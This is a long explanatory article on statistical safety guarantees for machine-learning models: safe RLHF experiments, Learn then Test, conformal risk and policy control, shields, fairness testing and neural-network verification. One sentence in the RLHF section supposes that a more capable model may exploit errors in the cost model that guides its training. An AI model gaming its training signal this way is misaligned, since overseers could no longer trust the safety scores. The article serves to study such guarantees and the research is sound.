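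The researchers trained three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The cost model classified between 97% and 99% of HC-RLHF's answers as safe, a higher share than for Safe RLHF. When both methods gave a safe answer, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. But both scoring models were also used to guide the training, so their scores are weak evidence of its success.

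As a second judge, the researchers used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on 100 unseen prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46 | 25 | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55 | 15 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49 | 18 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57 | 14 | 29 |

If the two methods were equally good, a difference in harmlessness at least as large as the one observed would occur about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen, excluding ties. For helpfulness, it would occur less than 1% of the time for both. The evidence that HC-RLHF made the models more helpful is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them less harmful, which is odd for a safety method. Each row also compares only one trained model with one other, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

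To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained the smallest model 30 times, with a limit of zero and δ = 0.1. Each time they resampled a training set of 1,000 from their data. Every candidate passed the safety test and proved safe on a large held-out set, so the results would have been the same without the test.

They also trained Llama with both methods under tighter limits, this time with 72,000 training examples. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met limits of −9 and −12. This fits the idea that the margin in training helps, but the researchers did only one run per limit, which they say is too few to estimate a failure rate.

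All three models are small enough to train on four graphics processors. The proof also applies to larger models, but a more capable model may be better at exploiting the cost model's errors.

### How much do zero failures prove?

An algorithm that fails 5% of the time will have no failures in 30 trials about one time in five. For several of the experiments, the table gives the highest true failure rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence.

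| Experiment | δ | Trials | Failures | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants, NDLR | 5% | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Insulin, main experiment | 5% | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Insulin, different starting range | 5% | 32 | 0 | 8.9% |
| Language model, Qwen2-1.5B | 10% | 30 | 0 | 9.5% |

The experiments with 200 trials comfortably support the promised rate. The extra insulin runs are too few to support it on their own. The language-model experiment has barely enough trials if its 30 resampled training sets count as independent, but they are not fully independent.

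These failure rates also depend on how good the candidates were. Candidate selection looks for solutions well inside the limit, so bad candidates may be uncommon, and when data are short the algorithm mostly returns NSF. Low failure rates are good for users, but they are weaker evidence that the safety test works than they seem. A harder trial would run the test on candidates that the researchers knew were slightly over the limit and count how many passed. If the bound is valid, at most a fraction δ should pass.

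In all of these experiments, the new cases came from the same source as the training data, whether a file of students, a simulator or a collection of prompts. The theorem holds under this condition, so the experiments check the mathematics and the code. They don't show how often a real population stays the same after a model goes into use.

### Use outside research

Evidence from real use is harder to find. UMass Amherst's list of the group's news, which runs to September 2022, includes papers, talks, awards from Google and Facebook, and Thomas's testimony to a US House task force on artificial intelligence, but no company, hospital or school that had used one of the algorithms. The list could easily have missed a private user, and it doesn't cover the four years since.

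Thomas and colleagues did not claim in 2019 that their algorithms were ready for practical use. They compared their experiments to early machine-learning work on a well-known set of breast-cancer records from Wisconsin. That work gave medical researchers tools to develop further, and nobody took it to mean that hospitals should start using the resulting classifiers.

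## Can a guarantee be added to a model that is already trained?

Many deployers never train a model. A hospital may buy its tumour network from a company that doesn't share the training data, so the hospital can't run a Seldonian algorithm. But it can still decide how to use the network's output. If the network gives each tumour a score between 0 and 1, the hospital can treat every tumour that scores above some cutoff as malignant. A lower cutoff misses fewer malignant tumours but causes more false alarms. If the hospital has its own records of tumours with confirmed diagnoses, it can use them as calibration data to choose the cutoff, and the guarantee then covers the network and cutoff together.

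### Learn then Test

Trying several cutoffs on the same tumours raises the risk of a false pass. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, deal with this by treating each setting as a separate hypothesis:

1. List the settings to consider.
2. For each one, assume that its risk is above the limit, and compute a p-value. This is the highest probability that a setting over the limit would do as well on the calibration data as this one did.
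3. Correct for the number of tests.
4. Keep the settings that pass. If none do, return nothing.

Suppose the hospital wants to miss at most 10% of malignant tumours, with δ = 0.05, and tries five cutoffs on 1,000 malignant tumours. The counts are invented, and the p-values come from the binomial distribution.

| Cutoff | Tumours missed | p-value | Bonferroni (p ≤ 0.01) | Fixed sequence (p ≤ 0.05) |
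|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 | below 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.2 | 66 | below 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.3 | 75 | 0.004 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.4 | 80 | 0.018 | Fail | Pass |
| 0.5 | 93 | 0.25 | Fail | Fail |

The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of tests, so each cutoff has to reach 0.01. *Fixed sequence testing* uses the full 0.05 every time, but the hospital must set the order in advance and stop at the first failure. Starting from the safest cutoff, the hospital approves four. It can approve an unsafe cutoff only if it approves the first unsafe one in the order, which happens with probability at most δ.

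The guarantee covers all the surviving cutoffs at once, so the hospital can compare them on the same data and choose the one with the fewest false alarms, which is probably 0.3 under Bonferroni and 0.4 under the fixed sequence. Without the correction, the guarantee is weaker. *IntroConformal* (2026), which describes a filter for false statements by models that answer questions about images, calculates that testing each threshold separately at a limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.1 controls the risk of all of them together only at 0.170.

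As in the safety test, the choice of formula matters. With 80 misses, the simple version of Hoeffding's inequality gives a p-value of 0.45, instead of the 0.018 from the exact binomial calculation. The exact calculation doesn't apply to losses that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a model misses. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues take the smaller of two bounds: a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality, and a binomial probability multiplied by e (about 2.72). With 80 misses, this gives 0.048.

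The method also works when the risk rises and falls along the list. The employer in the résumé example could keep the least-squares line and multiply its predictions by an adjustable factor. In that population the gap between the groups is 0.67 at a factor of 1, zero at 1.5 and 0.4 at 1.8. Learn then Test could find a factor near 1.5, given a valid p-value for the gap. The adjusted line would be the same as one trained for fairness, so it would lose the same amount of accuracy.

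If there are several limits, each setting's p-value is the largest of its p-values for the individual limits. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on an image classifier that had to limit two kinds of error, using 8,000 calibration images and 1,000 random splits of the data. With δ = 10%, one version of the correction broke a limit in 10% of the splits. The splits reuse the same images, so they are not independent trials, but the method seems to be only slightly stricter than δ requires, if at all.

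### When a safer setting is always known

*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) had earlier solved a simpler case. The model returns a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one brain scan, and a setting λ controls the size of the set. The user assigns a penalty to each mistake. In the paper's example, the penalty is 100 for leaving out a stroke and 0.1 for leaving out "normal".

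Adding a diagnosis to the set can never increase the cost, so the risk can only fall as λ rises. The method computes an upper confidence bound on the risk at every λ, then picks the smallest λ for which the bound is below the limit there and at every larger λ. It needs no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason as the fixed sequence. The hospital's miss rate also moves in only one direction as the cutoff rises, so the hospital could consider every possible cutoff instead of five and take the highest one with at most 84 misses.

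The guarantee has the same form as the Seldonian condition, with g equal to the risk minus the limit. It holds however bad the model is, but a bad model will need large sets, and a set that lists every diagnosis meets any limit without helping the doctor. Bates and colleagues also note that the training data may come from a different population, as long as the calibration data come from the population the model will be used on, so the method suits a hospital that bought its network.

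### Settling for an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, limit the average loss instead. For n calibration cases and losses of at most B, they choose the least cautious λ that satisfies

(total loss on the calibration cases + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands for the next case, which might go as badly as possible. With 1,000 tumours and a limit of 10%, the rule allows 99 misses, compared with 84 for the high-probability bound. The hospital could use the cutoff of 0.5.

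The proof starts with a λ chosen as if the next patient's result were already in the data, so that the average loss over all n + 1 patients is at most α. If the order of the patients carries no information (*exchangeability*), the next patient is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so their expected loss is at most α. The real rule uses the largest possible loss in place of that patient's unknown result, so its λ is at least as cautious.

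*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is also taken over possible calibration sets. A hospital, however, calibrates once and may keep the cutoff for years. If 100 hospitals each chose the highest cutoff that missed 99 of their 1,000 calibration cases, about 48 of them would have a true miss rate above 10%, most by less than a percentage point.

The spread is similar on real images. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the rule to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits, each with 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If those rates are roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits were over the limit, although some of the variation comes from measuring each result on only 781 images.

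A method's name doesn't reliably show which guarantee it provides. *IntroConformal* calls its method conformal risk control, but its formula is a high-probability guarantee. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes conformal risk control as keeping an expected risk below the limit "with high probability", which mixes a bound on the average with a high-probability guarantee. A deployer can distinguish the two by checking the formula for a δ, which a bound on the average doesn't have.

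The rule for averages also needs a risk that moves in only one direction as the setting changes. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever limit the user sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the problem to a lack of *stability*. A method is stable if adding or removing one record hardly changes the chosen setting. The paper proves that stability is enough to control the risk, and a risk that only falls is one way to get it.

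### Regulating a new policy with an old one

A cutoff changes what a deployer does with a prediction. It is less obvious what to adjust when the model chooses actions, because no setting makes a given action less harmful. Conformal policy control, the method that Prinster and colleagues propose, adjusts how often the model takes each action. It starts from an old policy π₀ that the user trusts and a new one π that someone has optimised, and gives each action a probability proportional to

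min(π, β × π₀).

The cap β limits how much more likely an action can become than it was under the old policy, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy.

In the importance-sampling example, the new insulin policy raises the share of high-dose days from 20% to 60%, and the estimated rate of low blood sugar from 3.6% to 6.8%. Suppose the clinic accepts a rate of up to 5%. The algorithm raises the cap β in small steps, reweights the old records to estimate the rate at each step, and stops before the estimate exceeds 5%. As in conformal risk control, it adds one imaginary case with the worst outcome and the largest weight. It stops at a cap of about 1.1, which gives the high dose on about 35% of days.

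The clinic doesn't have to retrain anything. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β × π₀/π, or always if that number is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. At a cap of 1.1, it accepts 37% of proposed high doses and every low dose. Redrawing takes extra computation, but the clinic can change its limit later and reuse both policies.

The guarantee is a bound on the average loss:

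E[loss] ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

ε measures stability as the average relative change in β when one record replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. An unstable calibration could therefore allow noticeably more harm than the limit the user set.

The theorem assumes that the old policy's true risk is at most α. Prinster and colleagues argue that this assumption is weak, since a user can set α high enough to accept any reasonable baseline. A higher α, however, makes the guarantee looser. The theorem also requires the exact weights for the old records. After several rounds of updates, these take too long to compute, so the software approximates them. Its guarantee is therefore approximate, in the terms used for Seldonian algorithms.

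In experiments with artificial constraints, conformal policy control kept violations at or below the limit. The protein-design task used artificial sequences of 32 symbols and a language model of 14 million parameters. Without control, over 80% of the proposals soon became unusable. Limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations, but a rule that lets 60% of proposals fail is hardly a safety limit. On three prediction data sets, the algorithm chose which records to learn from, with a 20% limit on forbidden choices, and was sometimes more accurate than without the limit. In a fourth experiment, a standard optimiser exceeded a 40% limit at all three settings tried. With conformal policy control, it stayed well below 40% and earned similar or better rewards.

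### Could a Seldonian algorithm do the same?

Prinster and colleagues say that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but "cannot regulate an existing solution trained by some third-party algorithm". This is true of the safety test by itself, which can be run on a third-party model but can only accept or reject it. At a 5% limit, the test would reject the new insulin policy, and the clinic would be left with the old one.

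The framework does let a designer build an algorithm whose candidates are the capped mixtures of the old and new policies. For example, Learn then Test could start at the old policy and test higher and higher caps until one fails. On the same 1,000 days, with δ = 0.05 and the t bound, it would stop at a cap of about 0.63 and give the high dose on 24% of days. The clinic would then have regulated a third party's policy with a quasi-Seldonian guarantee. The share of high-dose days drops from 35% to 24% because the guarantee now covers how often the procedure fails instead of its average result.

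Both methods require the probability that each policy would choose each action, so customers can't use either method if the provider shows them only the chosen action.

### Shields

A *shield* also leaves the trained model unchanged, but it checks each action an agent is about to take and replaces the unsafe ones. It needs a *Markov decision process*, a model that lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions available in each, and the probability of each situation that could follow. The first shields guaranteed that nothing bad would ever happen. When outcomes are uncertain, such a shield may have to block almost every action, since most carry some tiny risk.

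Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that when a small probability of harm is allowed, no shield can both keep every agent within that limit and never interfere with a safe agent. In a simplified version of their example, a robot starts in room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, each room offers one harmless action and one that always ends badly, and the limit is 50%. A robot that takes the bad action in only one room is within the limit, but a robot that takes it in both always ends badly. The shield has no record of what the robot would have done in the other room, so to stop the unsafe robot it must block the bad action in at least one room. This also blocks a safe robot that takes the bad action only in that room.

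Heck and colleagues compare several solutions. A *pessimistic* shield assumes the worst about everything it can't observe. It is safe, but in their experiments it permitted the same actions as the old, strict shields. An *optimistic* shield assumes the best and blocks only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. A *saturated* shield fixes in advance which actions it permits, for example by permitting the bad action in room 1 but never in room 2, so that permitting anything more would break the limit. No algorithm can yet build saturated shields directly, so the researchers build shields step by step from logs of past behaviour. These shields stay safe throughout and permit more as the logs grow, but they may need very large logs.

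A shield protects against any agent, including one from an unknown provider, but only if the model of the process is right. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that nobody has such a model for the surroundings in which language-model agents work. They propose separate checks on the agent's plan, on whether the system was certified for its present surroundings, and on each movement as it happens. If each check holds with probability 99%, all three hold with probability at least 97%. That calculation requires each 99% to apply to the cases that reach that check, and earlier checks change which cases those are. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) notes that existing guarantees don't show how separate checks could control the risk of a whole system.

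### Recent uses with language models

Calibration suits large language models because few deployers can retrain one. *ThinkJev* (2026) uses Learn then Test to decide when a component called System 1 is confident enough to answer. With a 5% limit on errors, it answered 24.5% of the test decisions for Qwen3.5-27B and got 3.9% of those wrong. At the strictest limit, 1%, passing requires about 300 accepted groups of decisions even with no errors, and none of the three Qwen3.5 models accepted any. A fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted decisions at every limit, but its error rate was 10.5% at the 10% limit. *ThinkJev* reports this as a violation, although the method allows some failures and the margin of error includes 10%.

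Other systems filter text by splitting an answer into separate claims, scoring each one, and removing those below a calibrated threshold. Prinster and colleagues tried this on medical answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo, limiting the share of remaining claims that were false. This share can rise or fall as the threshold moves, so they used a version of conformal risk control that searches from the safest threshold downwards. Over 25 random splits, it stayed within the limit on average and kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test, often many more. Part of that advantage comes from its weaker guarantee, since Learn then Test's guarantee holds with high probability. The choice of method can also depend on the number of settings. *CARE* (2026), a system for checking medical summaries, uses conformal risk control with a single threshold to limit invented statements, but uses Learn then Test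 for omissions, which require choosing two settings together.

Removing claims leaves gaps in the text, so developers often ask a language model to rewrite the text so that it reads smoothly. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns that this can bring false claims back. The guarantee then applies to a list of claims that the reader never sees. The paper proposes sampling complete answers from a high-confidence region instead.

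*CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent that operates a phone. The user sets a limit on harm, and the agent carries out an action only if the action's risk score is below a threshold. According to the paper, a limit of 1% means that on average at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The formula's guarantee is slightly weaker, because it divides the harmful actions by all proposed actions, including those the agent never carried out. If the threshold stops half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the actions carried out could be harmful. Even if only 1% are harmful, a task of 50 independent actions has a 39% chance of including at least one harmful action, so a user who cares about whole tasks should calibrate on tasks rather than single actions.

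### Who does the work?

Whoever calibrates the model with these methods has to supply the data. The 1,000 malignant tumours in the example need confirmed diagnoses, and if one tumour in ten is malignant, the hospital has to follow up about 10,000 tumours. The provider can't easily do this for the hospital, because the provider's patients may differ from the hospital's. But the hospital doesn't need the training data, the network's weights or computing power for training, and it can use all its labelled cases for calibration.

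The hospital also picks the limit and the kind of guarantee, much as the user of a Seldonian algorithm picks a limit and δ, but it does so after someone else has determined the network's quality. Changing the cutoff only trades missed tumours against false alarms. If every cutoff that meets the 10% limit also flags half of the benign tumours, the hospital needs a better network.

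## What can users establish by testing a model themselves?

A user who tests one finished model on fresh data gets the same statistical assurance as a Seldonian safety test that uses the same bound. The proof behind the safety test holds for any model chosen without the test data, whether a search routine, a statistician or an outside company chose it. If the tumour network the hospital bought misses 80 of 1,000 malignant tumours in such a test, at one preset cutoff, the exact binomial bound lets the hospital conclude with 95% confidence that the network misses at most 10% of malignant tumours. Those 1,000 tumours would not support a stronger claim if the algorithm running the test had also trained the network.

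The algorithm helps mostly before the test, by looking for a model that will pass. A user's own test can reject a bad model but can't produce a better one. A model just inside the limit is also hard to approve. If the network's true miss rate were 9.5%, the hospital would need about 9,700 malignant tumours for an even chance of passing, compared with about 600 at 8%. A skilled user can get the same benefit as the algorithm by training towards a stricter target.

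The algorithm also keeps the test data out of training, which a user has to remember to do, and computes the bound. For a single error rate, computing the bound saves little work, because common statistical packages do it in one line. Keeping the test and training data separate helps more, because people mix them without noticing.

A user's own test can be better than the algorithm's in one respect, because the user can collect new cases from where the model will be used. The algorithm takes its safety data from the same dataset as its training data.

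*Science of Safe AI* is more critical of testing, describing it as widely used but lacking formal guarantees. It lists statistical verification as a separate technique. The two differ in how the user picks the cases. A user can support a guarantee by computing a bound from a random sample of the population, but not by testing cases an engineer chose, even a thousand of them.

### How many cases does a test take?

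If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a user who sees no failures in n trials can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the user needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

A single failure raises the requirement considerably.

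| Failures seen | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,100 |

The user has to choose the number of trials in advance, because extending the test after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass. A good model can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the allowed rate, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

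How hard it is to run 30,000 trials depends on the application. A simulator might run them overnight. If one in ten tumours were malignant, a hospital would have to follow up 300,000 tumours to get the same assurance about missed malignant ones.

Estimating an ordinary error rate takes fewer cases. With Hoeffding's inequality, a user needs about 3,745 cases to be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 0.02 above the measured one. The user needs far fewer with the exact binomial method when the error rate is low.

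These figures apply to one model. If the user measures 1,000 models on the same cases and picks the best, the Bonferroni correction raises the Hoeffding figure from 3,745 cases to about 12,400. The required number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so testing a million models would take about 21,000 cases.

Splitting the data often requires fewer cases than the correction. A user could pick the best of the 1,000 models on one batch of 3,745 cases and test only that model on a second batch of the same size, for a total of 7,490. With two equal batches and δ = 0.05, splitting needs less data whenever there are more than 20 models. A Seldonian algorithm also selects a candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another.

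### Reusing a test set

The figure of 12,400 applies when all 1,000 models existed before the user saw any results. In practice, people look at the tumours a model missed, add similar images to the training data, retrain and test again on the same tumours. Each new model then depends on earlier test results, so the correction above no longer covers the final model.

Suppose someone writes 1,000 models that classify tumours by coin toss and scores each on 1,000 test tumours. Every model has a true accuracy of 50%, but the highest score will be about 55% by chance. The correction for 1,000 models has a margin of 7 percentage points, which is enough to cover this 5-point error.

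Now suppose the same person swaps the answers of every model that scored below half, then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 models on each tumour. After the swap, each model is right on about 51.3% of the test tumours, and the majority vote is right on about 79%. On new tumours, the vote is still no better than a coin toss. Subtracting 7 points would leave an accuracy of 72% that appears certain. The subtraction fails here because the vote is an extra model built from the test results.

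No honest user would do this on purpose, but each round of adjusting a model to its test errors uses a little of the same information. The user can't tell from the score how much of the improvement is real.

Reusing test data a limited number of times can be safe if the user learns only that a model failed and stops at the first pass. The tenth model then depends only on the fact that the first nine failed, so the user could in principle have listed all ten in advance. The total risk is at most ten times the risk of each test. Under Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the total risk at 5% and the margin at 0.02 takes about 6,600 cases, instead of 3,745 for a single test. Once the user sees scores or individual errors, this argument no longer holds, and the final model needs to be tested on unused data.

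Organisers of technical competitions keep entrants' tuning separate from the final test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the teams set their tools' parameters before the final test sets became public. A user working alone has no organiser to enforce this separation. A Seldonian algorithm enforces it within a single run, but not if the user reads the safety results and runs the algorithm again.

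### Testing for discrimination

Users need records with known outcomes to test a model's accuracy, but not for some fairness tests, which compare the model's answers with each other. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) presents *Themis*, a program that tests decision software this way. Brun later co-wrote the 2019 Seldonian paper.

The user gives Themis the software, a confidence level, an acceptable error and a description of valid inputs. Themis invents inputs at random, runs the software on them and computes two scores:

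- The *group score* is the difference between the highest and lowest rates of positive decisions among the groups.
- The *causal score* is the share of inputs for which changing only the protected characteristic, such as race, changes the decision.

The causal score can reveal discrimination that the group score misses. In one of Galhotra and colleagues' examples, a bank lends to a random 30% of purple applicants and to the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The group score is zero, although the bank treats the two groups differently.

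Testing a model with Themis takes little effort because Themis generates its own inputs. Estimating a group score to within 5 percentage points at 99% confidence takes at most about 660 random inputs per group. Galhotra and colleagues used Themis to test 20 models that predict income or creditworthiness, 12 of which were produced by methods designed to avoid discrimination. The table shows some of the results on US census data.

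| Model | Designed to be fair on | Race: group score | Race: causal score | Gender: group score | Gender: causal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Gender | 36.6% | 38.4% | 0.5% | 11.3% |
| Decision tree | Race | 2.3% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Naive Bayes | Gender | 2.4% | 2.9% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| Naive Bayes | Race | 0.1% | 0.1% | 35.2% | 34.5% |
| Logistic regression | Neither | 0.02% | 2.8% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

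The decision tree designed to be fair on gender had a low group score for gender, but changing only the person's gender still reversed 11% of its decisions. Its scores for race were much worse.

Small scores should be read with some caution. Galhotra and colleagues prove that the causal score can never be lower than the group score, yet several of their measured causal scores are lower, by up to 1.7 points. Sampling error must account for this, so the second decimal place means little. Themis also stops sampling when its margin of error, based on the normal distribution, is small enough. If it has found no discrimination when it reaches its minimum number of inputs, that margin is zero and it stops at once. By the 3/n rule, a user would need about 30,000 inputs with no changed decisions to support a score below 0.01%.

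One model with no fairness measures had a causal score of 98.1% for race and country of origin together, but only 0.05% for race alone. An input counts towards the joint score if any other combination of race and country changes the decision. The census data include dozens of countries, so one country with an unusual effect could produce most of the 98.1%.

A more basic limitation is that Themis draws its inputs uniformly from everything the description allows, including combinations that rarely occur, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate. Its scores therefore describe possible applicants rather than the people who apply. A user can supply realistic inputs instead, but Themis then gives no confidence level. Even a causal score of zero does not rule out different errors for different groups. The employer's line does not use the applicant's group, so changing the group cannot change a prediction,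 and its causal score is exactly zero. Its errors still differ by 0.67 between the groups.

Later tools search for discriminatory inputs instead of relying on random sampling. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) reports that one method, which analyses the paths through a model's logic, generated 3.72 times as many successful tests as Themis on 12 benchmarks. Another, *Aequitas*, also uses the inputs it finds to retrain the model. Such searches are good for finding faults, but the cases they find aren't a random sample, so users can't use them to estimate how common the faults are.

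*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presents VeriFair, a tool that draws samples until it has enough to decide whether a model meets a fairness specification. An ordinary 95% bound is not valid when used this way. If a user recomputes the bound after every 100 tumours, up to 1,000, and stops at the first pass, a network just over the limit will pass roughly one time in six instead of one in twenty. VeriFair uses adaptive concentration inequalities, which remain valid when the data determine the stopping point.

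Bastani and colleagues report that VeriFair verified a recurrent neural network more than 100,000 times larger than any that earlier fairness verifiers had handled. The guarantee is still probabilistic, but they point out that the user can make the chance of error extremely small. With Hoeffding's inequality, reducing it from 5% to one in a billion takes only about seven times as many samples. This is easy when a computer generates the samples, but a user with a fixed file of records may run out before the tool reaches a decision.

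### Proving a property for every input

In formal verification, the user specifies a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove, without sampling, that the network meets the condition everywhere in the region. A common example is local robustness, where the region contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount in each pixel, and the condition is that the label stays the same.

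The leading programs compute bounds layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might take an input x between −1 and 1 and output the sum of two hidden units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). To prove that the output never exceeds 1.5, the program first calculates that each unit lies between 0 and 1. Adding these bounds shows only that the output lies between 0 and 2, so the program splits the input range at x = 0. In each half, one unit is always zero and the other is at most 1, so the output is at most 1, which completes the proof.

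Larger networks need many more splits. Each unit of this kind can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Good programs use tight bounds to avoid examining most of these combinations, and search for counterexamples, since a single one proves that the constraint doesn't always hold.

The annual competition mentioned above tested 13 programs on 3,373 properties in its 2026 main track, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The winner, *α,β-CROWN*, settled 94% of the properties.

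| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
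| Whole main track | | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 209 |

The collision-avoidance properties once took from seconds to days to check, and some attempts never finished. Three programs now settle all of them with a time limit of about two minutes each. The largest network has 138 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the smallest language model in Chittepu and colleagues' experiments.

Size is only part of the difficulty. The vision transformers are tiny, and their designers simplified them to make verification easier, but α,β-CROWN still could not prove or disprove more than a third of their properties. The benchmark deliberately excludes properties that a basic method can prove, so that fraction overstates how often verification fails on ordinary images.

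A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong verdict or reported a counterexample that could not be substantiated. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, made 94 such errors, and α,β-CROWN made one. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. These proofs may be correct, but Ladner and colleagues warn that this benchmark may not expose false proofs, because its designers removed most cases with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

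Even a correct proof usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with exact numbers. Computers round numbers, and Ladner and colleagues note that the result for an input very close to the boundary can depend on how the software does the arithmetic.

### Why a proof says little about averages

The hospital's limit is an average over patients. Formal verification doesn't address averages, because a proof treats every input in the region alike, however often it occurs. To prove a miss rate, the hospital would need a formula for the set of all images that show a malignant tumour, which nobody has, and would need to know how common each kind of image is.

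Whether a model is fair can depend on the population it is used on. The employer's line, ŷ = 2x/3, has a gap of 0.67 between groups whose average aptitudes differ by 2, but no gap between groups with the same average aptitude. Anything a program could prove about the line's outputs would be true in both populations, so the program couldn't tell whether the line was fair in either one.

The regions may not match what the user cares about. One of the competition's sentence classifiers detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human. For each sentence, researchers generated rewordings with the same meaning, turned them into lists of numbers and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof covers every point in that box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but it doesn't cover a new rewording that falls outside the box. Some of the 662 counterexamples may therefore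 be harmless, and some of the 418 proofs may leave out phrasings that people use.

Users can combine proofs about individual inputs with sampling to estimate how often such proofs are possible. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, a program could prove that the label is correct and stays correct under any change of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in each pixel. If the test images are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that such a proof exists for at least 64.8% of the population. A designer could use the same figure as a constraint in a Seldonian algorithm, but the proofs would make the safety test slow. Of the proof attempts here, 6.6% ran out of time after 1,000 seconds each.

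### Finding behaviour that nobody specified

Bounds, fairness scores and proofs all start from a property someone has written down. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that a behavioural constraint does too. A user with a finished model can look directly for behaviour that nobody anticipated.

The decision tree in the Themis experiments, for example, was designed to be fair on gender. A safety test on gender alone, using the group score, might well have passed it without revealing the problem with race. Themis found that problem because it can search every combination of characteristics, so the user doesn't have to suspect a particular one. The census models have 13 inputs, which makes 8,191 combinations. To keep this manageable, Themis skips any combination that contains one already over the threshold, since adding characteristics can never lower the score. For the causal score, this typically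 cut the number of tests by a factor of about 26.

Themis looks only for discrimination, whereas people who read a model's outputs can notice any problem they recognise on sight. The 3/n rule gives a rough idea of how much they should read. A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one example of anything that happens 1% of the time. To find rare problems, users need to search deliberately, trying unusual inputs and attempting to make the model fail. They don't need a random sample for this, because one confirmed failure shows that the problem exists.

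Some problems are visible only in quantities that the constraint doesn't cover. In the insulin study, plotting a whole day of blood sugar under the new policies would have shown a doctor the trade-off.

Once a user has found a problem, they can turn it into a constraint and train again, with new data for the safety test.

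## How can a provider's claim of a guarantee be checked?

Suppose the company that sold the hospital its tumour network claims to have trained it with a Seldonian algorithm, under a limit of 10% on missed malignant tumours and with δ = 0.05. The hospital saw none of this. It no longer has to trust the network itself, but it has to trust the algorithm, its code and the company's data. The claim rests on five things:

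- The code does what the proof assumes.
- Nobody used the held-out data to choose the network.
- The company states δ, and really used that value.
- The assumptions behind the bound are true.
- The company has not left failed attempts out of its report.

### What evidence bears on each?

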